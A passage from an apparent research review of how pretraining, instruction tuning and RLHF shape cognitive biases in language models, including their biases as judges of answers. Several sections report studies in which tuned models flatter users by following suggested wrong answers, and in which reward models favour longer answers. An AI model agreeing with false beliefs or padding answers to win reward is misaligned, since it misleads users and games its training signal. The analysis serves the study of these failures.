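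The decoy results don't fit this pattern. Flan-T5 shows the effect only when the target is cheaper, and Mistral-Instruct only when it is more expensive. Scores along the GPT-3 line mostly move from negative towards zero, which is hard to describe as growing bias. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 because it already chose the more expensive of two products almost every time, so adding the decoy could hardly raise that share. With the decoy present, the model sometimes chose the decoy, which cost even more.

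The study's only evidence on RLHF is its comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. The certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67, but the belief scores rose much less. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that RLHF can amplify bias further, but acknowledged that OpenAI has not published enough about these models to rule out other causes. Their evidence on instruction tuning is better, because the makers of Flan-T5 described its training openly and Mistral-Instruct had, according to the researchers, only instruction tuning. But the developers used different instruction data, so the study can't show which part of the data matters.

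GPT-4, the study's point of reference, sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers gave it one worked example and compared it with text-davinci-003, also given one example. GPT-4 scored much higher on the decoy with an expensive target (0.38 against 0.00) and much lower on certainty (0.20 against 0.43). On the other three scores, the two models differed by no more than 0.06. The newer, more heavily trained model was therefore more biased on one test and less biased on another. Adding the example lowered text-davinci-003's certainty score from 0.67 to 0.43, a change more than half as large as the rise that the researchers credit to RLHF.

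In one small test of size, the paper compares the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of Flan-T5. The larger model scored higher on certainty, on valid arguments and on the decoy with a cheaper target, and lower on invalid arguments and on the decoy with a more expensive target. At least the decrease on the decoy is misleading, because it comes from the larger model's fixed preference for expensive products. The paper gives two contradictory explanations for the decrease on invalid arguments. A figure caption attributes it to the larger model's better accuracy on arguments with invented words, while the text attributes it to worse accuracy. By the paper's own formula, only better accuracy on those arguments would lower the score. Two sizes of one model are too few to support a trend.

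### Getting an answer out of a base model

Itzhak and colleagues inferred a base model's choice from the probabilities it gave to fixed answers such as "Option 1" and "Option 2". Some phrases are likely whatever the question, so to correct for this the researchers divided each answer's probability by the probability of the same phrase after the word "Answer:" alone.

corrected score of an option = P(option | full prompt) ÷ P(option | "Answer:")

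Suppose a model gives "Option 1" a probability of 3% and "Option 2" a probability of 6% after the full prompt. Without the correction, Option 2 wins. Now suppose the model gives "Option 1" 1% and "Option 2" 4% after the word "Answer:" alone. The correction divides each option's full-prompt probability by this baseline to measure how much the full prompt raised it. Option 1 scores 3 and Option 2 scores 1.5, so Option 1 wins.

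The tuned models just wrote their answers. In small-scale checks, the researchers applied the correction to tuned models too and got similar results, so the difference in method probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

### A model that ignores the options

A more serious objection is that a base model may score near zero for bias because it ignores the content of the options. Itzhak and colleagues report that davinci almost always chose the last option in the decoy test, whatever it was.

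The researchers used every possible order of the options, so the target comes last in half of the prompts with two products and in a third of those with three. A model that always picks the last option would therefore choose the target 50% of the time without the decoy and 33% of the time with it, for a score of −0.17. The certainty test has two options in both versions, so the same habit would give 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. A model that calls every argument valid, or every argument invalid, would score 0 on belief bias. davinci scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the decoys, 0.00 on certainty, and 0.00 and 0.04 on belief bias, which is almost exactly what a model would get if it answered this way regardless of what the options were.

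Perhaps davinci wasn't making a choice in any useful sense, and tuning taught it to read the question, after which a bias could appear. So the rise from 0.00 to 0.24 to 0.67 doesn't show that tuning made a rational chooser irrational. The tuned models' biases are still real. On houses, the decoy's effect on text-davinci-003 grew as the price gap between the two original options widened, so the model was clearly reacting to the values in the prompt. It remains uncertain whether tuning created the bias or made an existing one visible.

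The objection is weaker for Mistral. Choosing by position alone would give −0.17 on both decoy scores, but base Mistral scored 0.03 and −0.05, so its choices must have depended on the products in some way. If they also depended on the gambles, its certainty score of 0.03 would reflect a real absence of bias, and the rise to 0.29 in Mistral-Instruct would be a real effect of tuning.

Itzhak and colleagues put a few solved examples before each question to teach the models the format without hinting at the answer. The examples were arbitrary choices for the decoy and certainty tests, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, and short problems for belief bias, such as how many sodas a customer can afford. If the base models had scored low only because they didn't understand the format, the examples should have raised their scores.

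Most base models' scores stayed low even with examples. This suggests that format is not the whole explanation, although a model can learn from such examples to reply "Option 1" or "Option 2" without weighing the options. Mistral, whose pair gave the clearest results in the study, was the exception. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. The examples raised Mistral-Instruct's score too, so a gap between the two may remain, but the base model showed a strong certainty effect before any instruction tuning.

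The belief test has correct answers, so it can show whether a model was doing the task rather than guessing. In the GPT-3 line, accuracy and bias rose together from davinci to text-davinci-003. Itzhak and colleagues took this as a sign that better accuracy does not remove bias, which is true of these three models. But the same pattern would appear if davinci were mostly guessing, since a guessing model is both inaccurate and unbiased. GPT-4 does not fit the pattern. It judged 84% of the arguments correctly, more than any of the three, and in this analysis its belief scores (0.07 and 0.49) were lower than those of both text-davinci models. Bias may first grow as a model gets better at interpreting the question, then shrink as its logic improves, but four models are not enough to establish this.

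Researchers can also look inside the network to check whether a base model already has the components that produce a bias. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version to study the tendency to agree with an answer that the user proposes, which resembles bandwagon bias but does not involve grading. It measures the effect of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In the later layers, the ten strongest heads had nearly the same average effect in both versions (0.118 and 0.117). In the early layers, the ten strongest heads of the tuned model averaged 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the heads were chosen for being strong in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, a head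 with a given effect in the base model had an effect about a third larger in the tuned model. Tuning seems to have strengthened part of a mechanism that was largely there already.

### The order of the options

A model that always picks the last option looks unbiased in the certainty test but would fail an order-swapped test completely. Tests of order sensitivity might therefore give more favorable results for tuning than Itzhak and colleagues' experiments did, and some do.

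One of the broadest sets of measurements comes from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The accuracy of one base model, LLaMA-30B, was 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to option A, but 41.2% when they moved them all to D. To measure this bias, they grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer, computed a model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. A model whose choices didn't depend on the options' letters or positions would score close to 0.

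The list of models includes five base models with tuned versions. The Llama-2 chat models have had both instruction tuning and RLHF. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five answer options, and MMLU has exam questions with four.

| Base model and tuned version | CommonsenseQA, no examples | CommonsenseQA, five examples | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 21.7 → 13.3 | 12.6 → 11.1 |
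| Llama-2 13B | 10.2 → 9.8 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 4.1 → 8.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.3 → 3.1 | 4.2 → 4.9 | 1.9 → 7.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.9 → 25.7 | 35.7 → 31.4 | 27.3 → 27.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 15.9 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 8.3 | 8.4 → 9.9 |

On CommonsenseQA without examples in the prompt, all five tuned models were less biased than their base models. With five examples, the two largest tuned models were about as biased as their base models. On MMLU with five examples, four of the five tuned models were more biased, and Llama-2 70B's bias rose from 1.9 in the base model to 7.7 in the tuned one. Tuning therefore appeared to reduce or increase order sensitivity depending on the prompt and the questions. Examples helped the larger base models most, which suggests that part of their bias without examples came from the task being unclear.

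Much of this bias is a preference for certain letters rather than certain positions. When the letters were removed from the prompt and GPT-3.5-Turbo had to name its chosen option in full, its bias score on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 1.0. Shuffling the letters so that, for example, B came first only lowered the score to 5.1. In the larger Llama-2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on some question sets, so models can also prefer positions independently of letters. This matters for judges that choose between "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", because an ordinary swap changes both an answer's letter and its position.

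Results also conflict for surveys, which have no correct answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, with the answer options in many different orders. They measured how much more often each model chose the option labelled "A" than an even split would predict, and this preference was about equally strong in base and tuned models. When they averaged each model's answers over all the orders to cancel out any preference for a letter, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year. The tuned models' answers varied much more from question to question. This supports the suspicion that many base models hardly respond to the content of such questions.

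Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, reversed the order of the options in 271 opinion questions. The average shift in answers was 24.9, 45.8 and 5.1 for the base Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and −9.8, −9.3 and −0.5 for the chat versions. Ignoring the sign, every chat model shifted less than its base model. The chat models also reacted less to most changes in a question's wording that are known to sway people, but they were more sensitive to typing errors, which people mostly ignore. Where an error significantly affected both versions, the chat model's shift was usually larger, and 81% larger on average.

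Tjuatja and colleagues attribute these differences to RLHF, since they saw no clear effect of instruction tuning alone. Their evidence for separating the two is weak because it rests largely on Solar, a version of Llama-2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF, whose developers used different data. When the order of the options was reversed, Solar shifted by −9.7, further from zero than the shift in either the base model or the chat version.

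The most recent of these studies reaches the opposite conclusion. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, asked models to match a customer's request, such as "I need a new PIN", to one of up to 150 labels. They report that tuned models have a stronger preference for labels near the top of the list. Their accuracy figures for the longest list don't show a consistent trend. One way to measure the preference is to ask how much accuracy improves when the correct label always comes first:

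| Model | Gain in the base version | Gain in the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The gain grew after tuning in two pairs and shrank in the other two. Several of these models could barely do the task. With the labels in their usual order, base Llama-2 7B was right 3% of the time and the tuned 13B model 2%. Their sensitivity to order is therefore weak evidence of how a competent model would behave.

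### Base models as judges

The most direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned models as judges is a test of self-preference in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each judge compared its own answers with another model's, in both orders, on 500 user instructions. Because a judge's answers may really be better, the paper combines the verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) into a reference verdict. The self-preference score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the reference panel prefers it. On a sample of 100 pairs, the panel's verdicts matched those of human annotators 74% of the time.

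The base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 percentage points for self-preference, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.2. Post-training appears to have removed a severe self-preference, though this comparison has the same weakness as the one between davinci and its successors, which gave the opposite result.

When the Instruct model judged its own answers against the base model's, it preferred its own 82.0% of the time. Its score of 0.2 is the difference in percentage points between that rate and the panel's, so the panel must have preferred the Instruct model's answers about 81.8% of the time and the base model's about 18%. The base model scored 25.6 as a judge, which means it preferred its own answers about 44% of the time. A judge choosing at random would prefer its own answers 50% of the time and score about 32. The base model's apparent self-preference is therefore smaller than a random judge's,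 and it could come entirely from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

That doesn't prove that the base model has no self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it also favoured its own answers over those of two other base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, whose answers should be closer in quality to its own, and guessing should produce less apparent bias there. The base judges saw two example verdicts before each question and the tuned judges saw none. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave the tuned judges examples too, which changed their preference for their own answers by at most four points. The finding that post-training does not make self-preference worse is reasonable for these models, but the 25-point improvement is not good evidence that it makes judges fairer.

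Scoring single answers is no easier for small base models. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares base and tuned judges on rubric grading, in which the judge scores a text against a written criterion. The 8-billion-parameter base model gave only scores of 0 or 10. Its tuned version wasn't much better, and gave its most common score on 67% to 95% of calls. The researchers declined to attribute any difference between the two to post-training. They argue that tuning gives a model of this size the ability to grade, and that comparing the two versions can't separate this change from anything else the model learned from tuning.

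Larger base models may allow a fairer comparison. When Chen and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B compare its answers with those of a smaller model, its preference for its own answers came within 0.4 points of the panel's. Random choices would match the panel that closely only if the two models' answers were about equally good, which is unlikely given the difference in size. Running order-swapped, length and bandwagon tests on a base model of that size and on its tuned version would show how tuning changes a judge's biases much more directly than the experiments with phones and gambles.

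## Whether the biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning

Flan-T5 showed a much stronger belief bias than its base model, T5. Instruction tuning may have created that bias, or it may have brought out a tendency from pretraining that hardly showed in T5.

If the biases come from the instruction data, two different base models fine-tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases. If they come from pretraining, a base model should end up with much the same biases whichever data it is fine-tuned on.

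Pretraining text contains many biased human choices, but a model might also develop a bias by misreading unbiased ones. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done, even when that behaviour clearly gave no information about what those people preferred. But both models had already been through later training, so this experiment can't separate its effect from that of pretraining.

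### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested the two predictions in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the instruction data of two models, a method they call cross-tuning. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have public training data and recipes. OLMo's usual instruction data is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's is Flan, which presents more than 1,000 language tasks as single instructions with answers.

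The researchers chose OLMo and T5 because tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. On valid arguments, tuning lowered OLMo's belief score from 0.04 to −0.32 but raised T5's to 0.50. It also lowered OLMo's certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 but raised T5's slightly.

The negative belief score means that tuned OLMo accepted valid arguments less often when their conclusions were believable than when they used invented words. On invalid arguments, it scored 0.53, so it rejected unbelievable conclusions much more often than conclusions in invented words. A tendency to answer "invalid" when an argument was about real things could explain both scores more simply than a distrust of believable conclusions.

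The released models differ in both pretraining and instruction data, so comparing them can't show which one caused the contrast. Itzhak and colleagues therefore tuned each base model on each dataset and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They then scored the twelve resulting models on 32 biases.

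Thirty of these biases came from an existing test in which the model plays a manager. In the test for anchoring, the model chooses what share of its equipment to devote to a new testing protocol. A second version of the prompt starts with the question of whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two chosen shares divided by the larger one, so a model that chooses 50% without the question and 70% with it scores 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29. Each bias in this test has 200 scenarios, with five variations of each. The other two biases were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. All 32 concern decisions and reasoning, not the grading of answers.

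The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save computation. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

### How much the random seed changes

Some biases changed direction when only the seed changed. With OLMo and Tulu-2, the score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 across the three seeds. With T5 and Flan, the score for the endowment effect, overvaluing something because one owns it, was 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51. Accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions, never differed by more than two percentage points between seeds.

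The variation in bias across seeds is large compared with the biases themselves, though Itzhak and colleagues call it moderate. Averaged over the 32 biases, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.08 and 0.13, depending on the combination, while the average absolute bias was between 0.07 and 0.11. A released model comes from a single training run, so a difference of 0.1 between a base model and its tuned version on one bias could easily be due to the seed.

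Averaging over seeds recovers part of the pattern. The averaged scores correlated at 0.49 with those of the original tuned OLMo and at 0.59 with those of Flan-T5. The strength of the biases was harder to reproduce. Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias and 0.90 for in-group bias, while the researchers' own T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10 and 0.19. The lighter training or the smaller dataset may have left these biases weaker, in which case the details of fine-tuning would considerably affect how strong a bias is.

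The seed may affect what a model writes more than how it represents a topic internally. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured social bias in a fine-tuned Llama model's internal representations and found a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds. That measure uses a different scale from the figures above, so they can't be compared directly.

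### Grouping the models

The two biases behind the original contrast give a first indication of what happened after the swap:

| Base model | Instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments (three seeds) | Certainty effect (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 |
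| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 |

On belief bias, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above zero, regardless of which data they were fine-tuned on. The certainty scores show the same tendency but are much noisier.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They then sorted the points into two groups, first by base model and then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted with a silhouette score. For a single model, it is

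silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, close to 0 when they overlap, and negative when models tend to lie nearer to the other group.

| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
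|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model predicts a model's biases better than the instruction data does, but its score of 0.104 is still low. A score of 0.5 would mean that models were twice as far from the other group as from their own. On average, models with different base models were only 12% farther apart than models with the same one. For instruction data, the difference was 4%. Much of the variation therefore came from neither source, and the seeds probably account for a large part of it.

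The researchers also shuffled the group labels 100 times to see how often random groupings would score as well. Grouping by base model passed this test in both versions. Grouping by instruction data passed only with the scenario scores, which describe each model with 6,000 numbers instead of 32. The instruction data therefore had a detectable effect, but in that version the silhouette score for grouping by instruction data was about half the score for grouping by base model. The paper concludes that biases come mainly from pretraining. This is reasonable as a ranking of the two causes, but the influence of pretraining was not overwhelming.

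### A second pair, and what could explain the grouping

A grouping by base model reflects every difference between OLMo and T5, not just their pretraining text. T5 has separate parts for reading a prompt and writing a response, while OLMo uses one network for both. T5 is also larger. The fine-tuning differed too, because the researchers kept settings close to each model's original recipe. OLMo was trained for about 5,500 steps of 128 examples, and T5 for 16,000 steps of 64. LoRA may also strengthen the grouping by base model, since it leaves the original parameters in place.

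Itzhak and colleagues addressed some of these problems with six models that other groups had tuned without LoRA. Three were built on Llama-2 7B and three on Mistral-7B, and these two base models are much more alike in design than OLMo and T5. Each model was tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users had shared. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data, almost the same gap as before.

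This is encouraging, but six models is a very small sample. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible split would occur by chance one time in ten. One team also tuned all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so that team's training methods could explain the result instead.

None of the models in the main experiment went through RLHF, so the experiment can't show whether training on human preferences would override the pattern from pretraining. It also can't show whether a judge's position bias or length bias follows the base model. Testing that would require repeating the same swap and having the models grade answers.

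### Hidden and visible bias

Base models often score close to zero and tuned models much higher, which may seem to conflict with the finding that pretraining matters more. Itzhak and colleagues reconcile the two findings by separating latent bias, a tendency the model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which tests measure. On this account, pretraining sets the pattern of a model's biases, while fine-tuning and the seed change how strongly they show. However, the researchers assumed this division when they designed the experiment and never measured the latent bias itself. Base OLMo and base T5 had nearly the same belief score, 0.04 and −0.03, and no one could have predicted from those scores that tuning would push the two models in opposite directions.

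Looking inside the network is a more direct way to search for a latent bias. Two 2026 studies with the same lead author did this for cues in multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. Their findings seem at first to disagree.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026) that post-training is largely responsible for these biases. Cues switched base Llama-3.1-8B from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, and its tuned version about 5,950 times. In OLMo-2, the share of known answers that the cues overturned rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning. They also searched the base models' internal activity for signs of which prompts would mislead the tuned versions. They found clear signs for direct suggestions but very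 little for other cues, such as an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception, because cues swayed its base version more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter some of the pretraining data and to write some of it, which Gupta and colleagues suggest as a possible reason. If they are right, pretraining data can pass the effects of other models' post-training on to a base model.

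*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) showed that the prompt format can change whether biases appear to come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. A chat format marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant, and base models have usually had little training on it. The researchers tested six pairs of base and tuned models in both chat format and plain text. The table shows how often cues overturned correct answers, counting only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without a cue.

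| Model | Plain text, base → tuned | Chat format, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 69.9% → 62.4% | 0.0% → 62.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 70.5% → 25.1% | 2.0% → 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 75.1% → 58.4% | 0.0% → 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 50.8% → 19.3% | 45.9% → 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 24.8% → 7.8% | 20.5% → 14.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33.1% → 43.0% | 19.4% → 77.4% |

In plain text, five of the six tuned models were less easily swayed than their base models, although the difference for the smaller Gemma model could be chance. In chat format, tuning seems to create the bias in four of the six models, but four of the base models could hardly do the task in that format. They answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. The July study gave base and tuned models identical prompts, prepared with the tuned model's tokenizer, so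 the same problem probably explains much of its result.

The October study also reset just eight attention heads in tuned models to the state they would have had without the cue. In three of the five models, this reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. To test whether tuning had built the cue-following into the heads, the researchers copied some of the base model's weights for six such heads into a tuned version of Llama. The modified model followed the cues as often as before.

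Fine-tuning base Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format. On questions chosen because cues had misled another tuned Llama, it gave the suggested wrong answer about 20% of the time before this tuning and 86% to 94% of the time after. A model tuned on 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. The small dataset can hardly have taught the model to defer to users' guesses, so it must mostly have activated a tendency that was already there.

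These results support the idea that pretraining supplies the mechanism, but they also suggest that "latent" can be a misleading word for the bias in base models. The base models followed the cues in plain text, and the bias was hidden only in a format they couldn't handle. Post-training still affects how strong the bias is. The cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in Tulu-3, which has the same base model. These results all come from multiple-choice questions. The benchmark behind both studies includes a test of position bias in a judge, but the July study left that test out because it did not fit the method.

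### Following a bias through training

Some developers release a model's intermediate versions, or checkpoints, so researchers can measure the same bias after each training stage. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, did this with Olmo-3-7B. They asked the model for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted it as biased on a question if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then placed each question in 30 everyday situations, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the model usually still gave the same answer, and shallow otherwise.

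Deep biases affected 9.8% of the 4,442 questions in the base model, 10.8% after instruction tuning and 12.6% at the end of post-training. The share with shallow biases rose over the same stages from 8.0% to 25.0% and then to 38.9%. The deepest biases in the instruction-tuned model matched the base model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest. "Monarch" was already the base model's favourite butterfly. When asked for a random number, the base model always gave 1, but the tuned model usually gave 42. The instruction data includes a request for a random number with the answer 42.

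This pattern resembles the latent and observed biases that Itzhak and colleagues describe, but here instruction tuning added new preferences as well as strengthening old ones. The new preferences depended on the wording of the question. A preference for monarchs is also not a cognitive bias in the sense used for judges, because no irrelevant cue causes it.

The internal basis for some traits forms very early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo-3-7B for patterns of activity that, when amplified, make the model's text more sycophantic, for example. Such patterns had appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and amplifying them still had this effect in the fully tuned model. But a model can represent flattery without being inclined to flatter, so this doesn't show when the bias itself formed.

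Decisions about risk show more clearly what tuning can change. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave gambles to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, a conversational model and a reasoning model with the same base model. The Think version's choices were much closer to those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff. The researchers saw no consistent effect from DPO or from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and they suspect that the two versions diverged during the initial fine-tuning on example responses. So pretraining does not fully determine a model's biases, at least when the fine-tuning data differ as much as chat and long chains of reasoning.

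Of the studies that compare training checkpoints, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closest to testing grading. It tests how models weigh sources. OLMo 3's score for telling a coherent description of a method from an incoherent one rose from 0.44 after instruction tuning to 0.61 at the end of post-training. Its score for detecting fabricated statistics stayed close to zero, at 0.02 and 0.06. Missing fabricated statistics is a judgement error rather than a bias, and the first checkpoint tested was already instruction-tuned, so the results can't show what the base model would have done.

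Preference training can also introduce a bias that neither pretraining nor instruction tuning had produced. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference was flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then rose sharply with DPO. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages, but its preference stayed near the starting level. The Instruct model's preference data ranks chat responses, which rewards certain assistant behaviour, while the Think model's data ranks a strong model's reasoning above a weak one's. This suggests the bias came from what the preference data rewarded rather than from DPO itself.

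## How RLHF can pass human preferences on to a judge

The preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 appeared during training on comparisons between answers. Human comparisons could introduce other preferences in the same way, such as one for long, agreeable or confident answers. RLHF would then train the model to write such answers, but few experiments have tested whether it would also lead the model to favour them as a judge.

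### From comparisons to a tuned model

RLHF needs a way to turn choices between answers into scores. Developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) ÷ [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and exp is the exponential function. The odds in favour of y₁ are exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), so they depend only on the difference between the scores.

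Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the steps that follow. Developers first train the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, they minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the rater chose, y_l is the one that the rater rejected, and σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−t)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The reward model has no separate measure of quality, so any feature that helps to predict the raters' choices can raise an answer's score.

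Suppose, for example, that the learned reward rises by 0.01 for every extra token, and that one of two equally good answers is 100 tokens longer. The longer answer scores 100 × 0.01 = 1 point more, which multiplies the predicted odds that a rater prefers it by e, or about 2.7. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time instead of 50%.

Next, developers train the language model to write high-scoring answers while staying close to the model it started from. They maximise

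average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. π_ref is the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is the average of log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, the model could end up giving only a few high-scoring answers, or move towards text that the reward model can't score accurately.

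The best possible model under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal tuned model, π*, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. In the invented example, this multiplies the odds of writing the longer answer rather than the shorter one by exp(1 ÷ β), which is 7.4 if β is 0.5 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but with a weak penalty, a slight bias in the reward can become a strong bias in the model's writing.

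Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The tuned model is therefore an implicit reward model. With both models, we can tell which of two answers has the higher reward by checking which one's probability grew by the larger factor. DPO substitutes the expression for r into the loss above, so developers can train the language model directly on comparisons.

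The same solution shows when RLHF strengthens a bias and when it weakens one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the change in how often a model's answers have some unwanted feature, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the symbols used here, it is

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z(x)

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, m₁ is the average of exp(r ÷ β) among those answers, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. Suppose, as another invented example, that 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief and that m₁ is twice m₀. The share then rises to 33%. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the share falls, and if the starting model almost never agrees with the belief, RLHF has little to amplify. Because the exponential gives great weight to extreme scores, a few agreeing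 answers with very high rewards can raise the share even when correcting answers score better on average.

### Answers and verdicts

All these formulas concern the probability of an answer to a user's prompt. When the same model acts as a judge, its output is a verdict such as "A" or "B". RLHF directly changes the probability of that verdict only if the training prompts include grading tasks. Otherwise, it can affect the verdict only through parameters that the model uses for both writing and grading. A model could learn to write long answers and still grade long and short answers fairly.

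Reward models are themselves judges, because their whole task is to score answers. A length bias in a reward model is therefore a grading bias, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained with that reward model would have the same bias when asked to grade.

Preference training can also shape a judge's verdicts directly. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DPO on good and bad judgements reduced position and length bias in a family of judges called SFR-Judges.

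### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the role of answer length at every step of RLHF. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and worse answers, so no human rater chose between them.

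| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation between reward and length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The researchers calculated the correlations among eight answers to the same prompt. For the last column, they compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO, so any remaining gain in reward had to come from something other than length.

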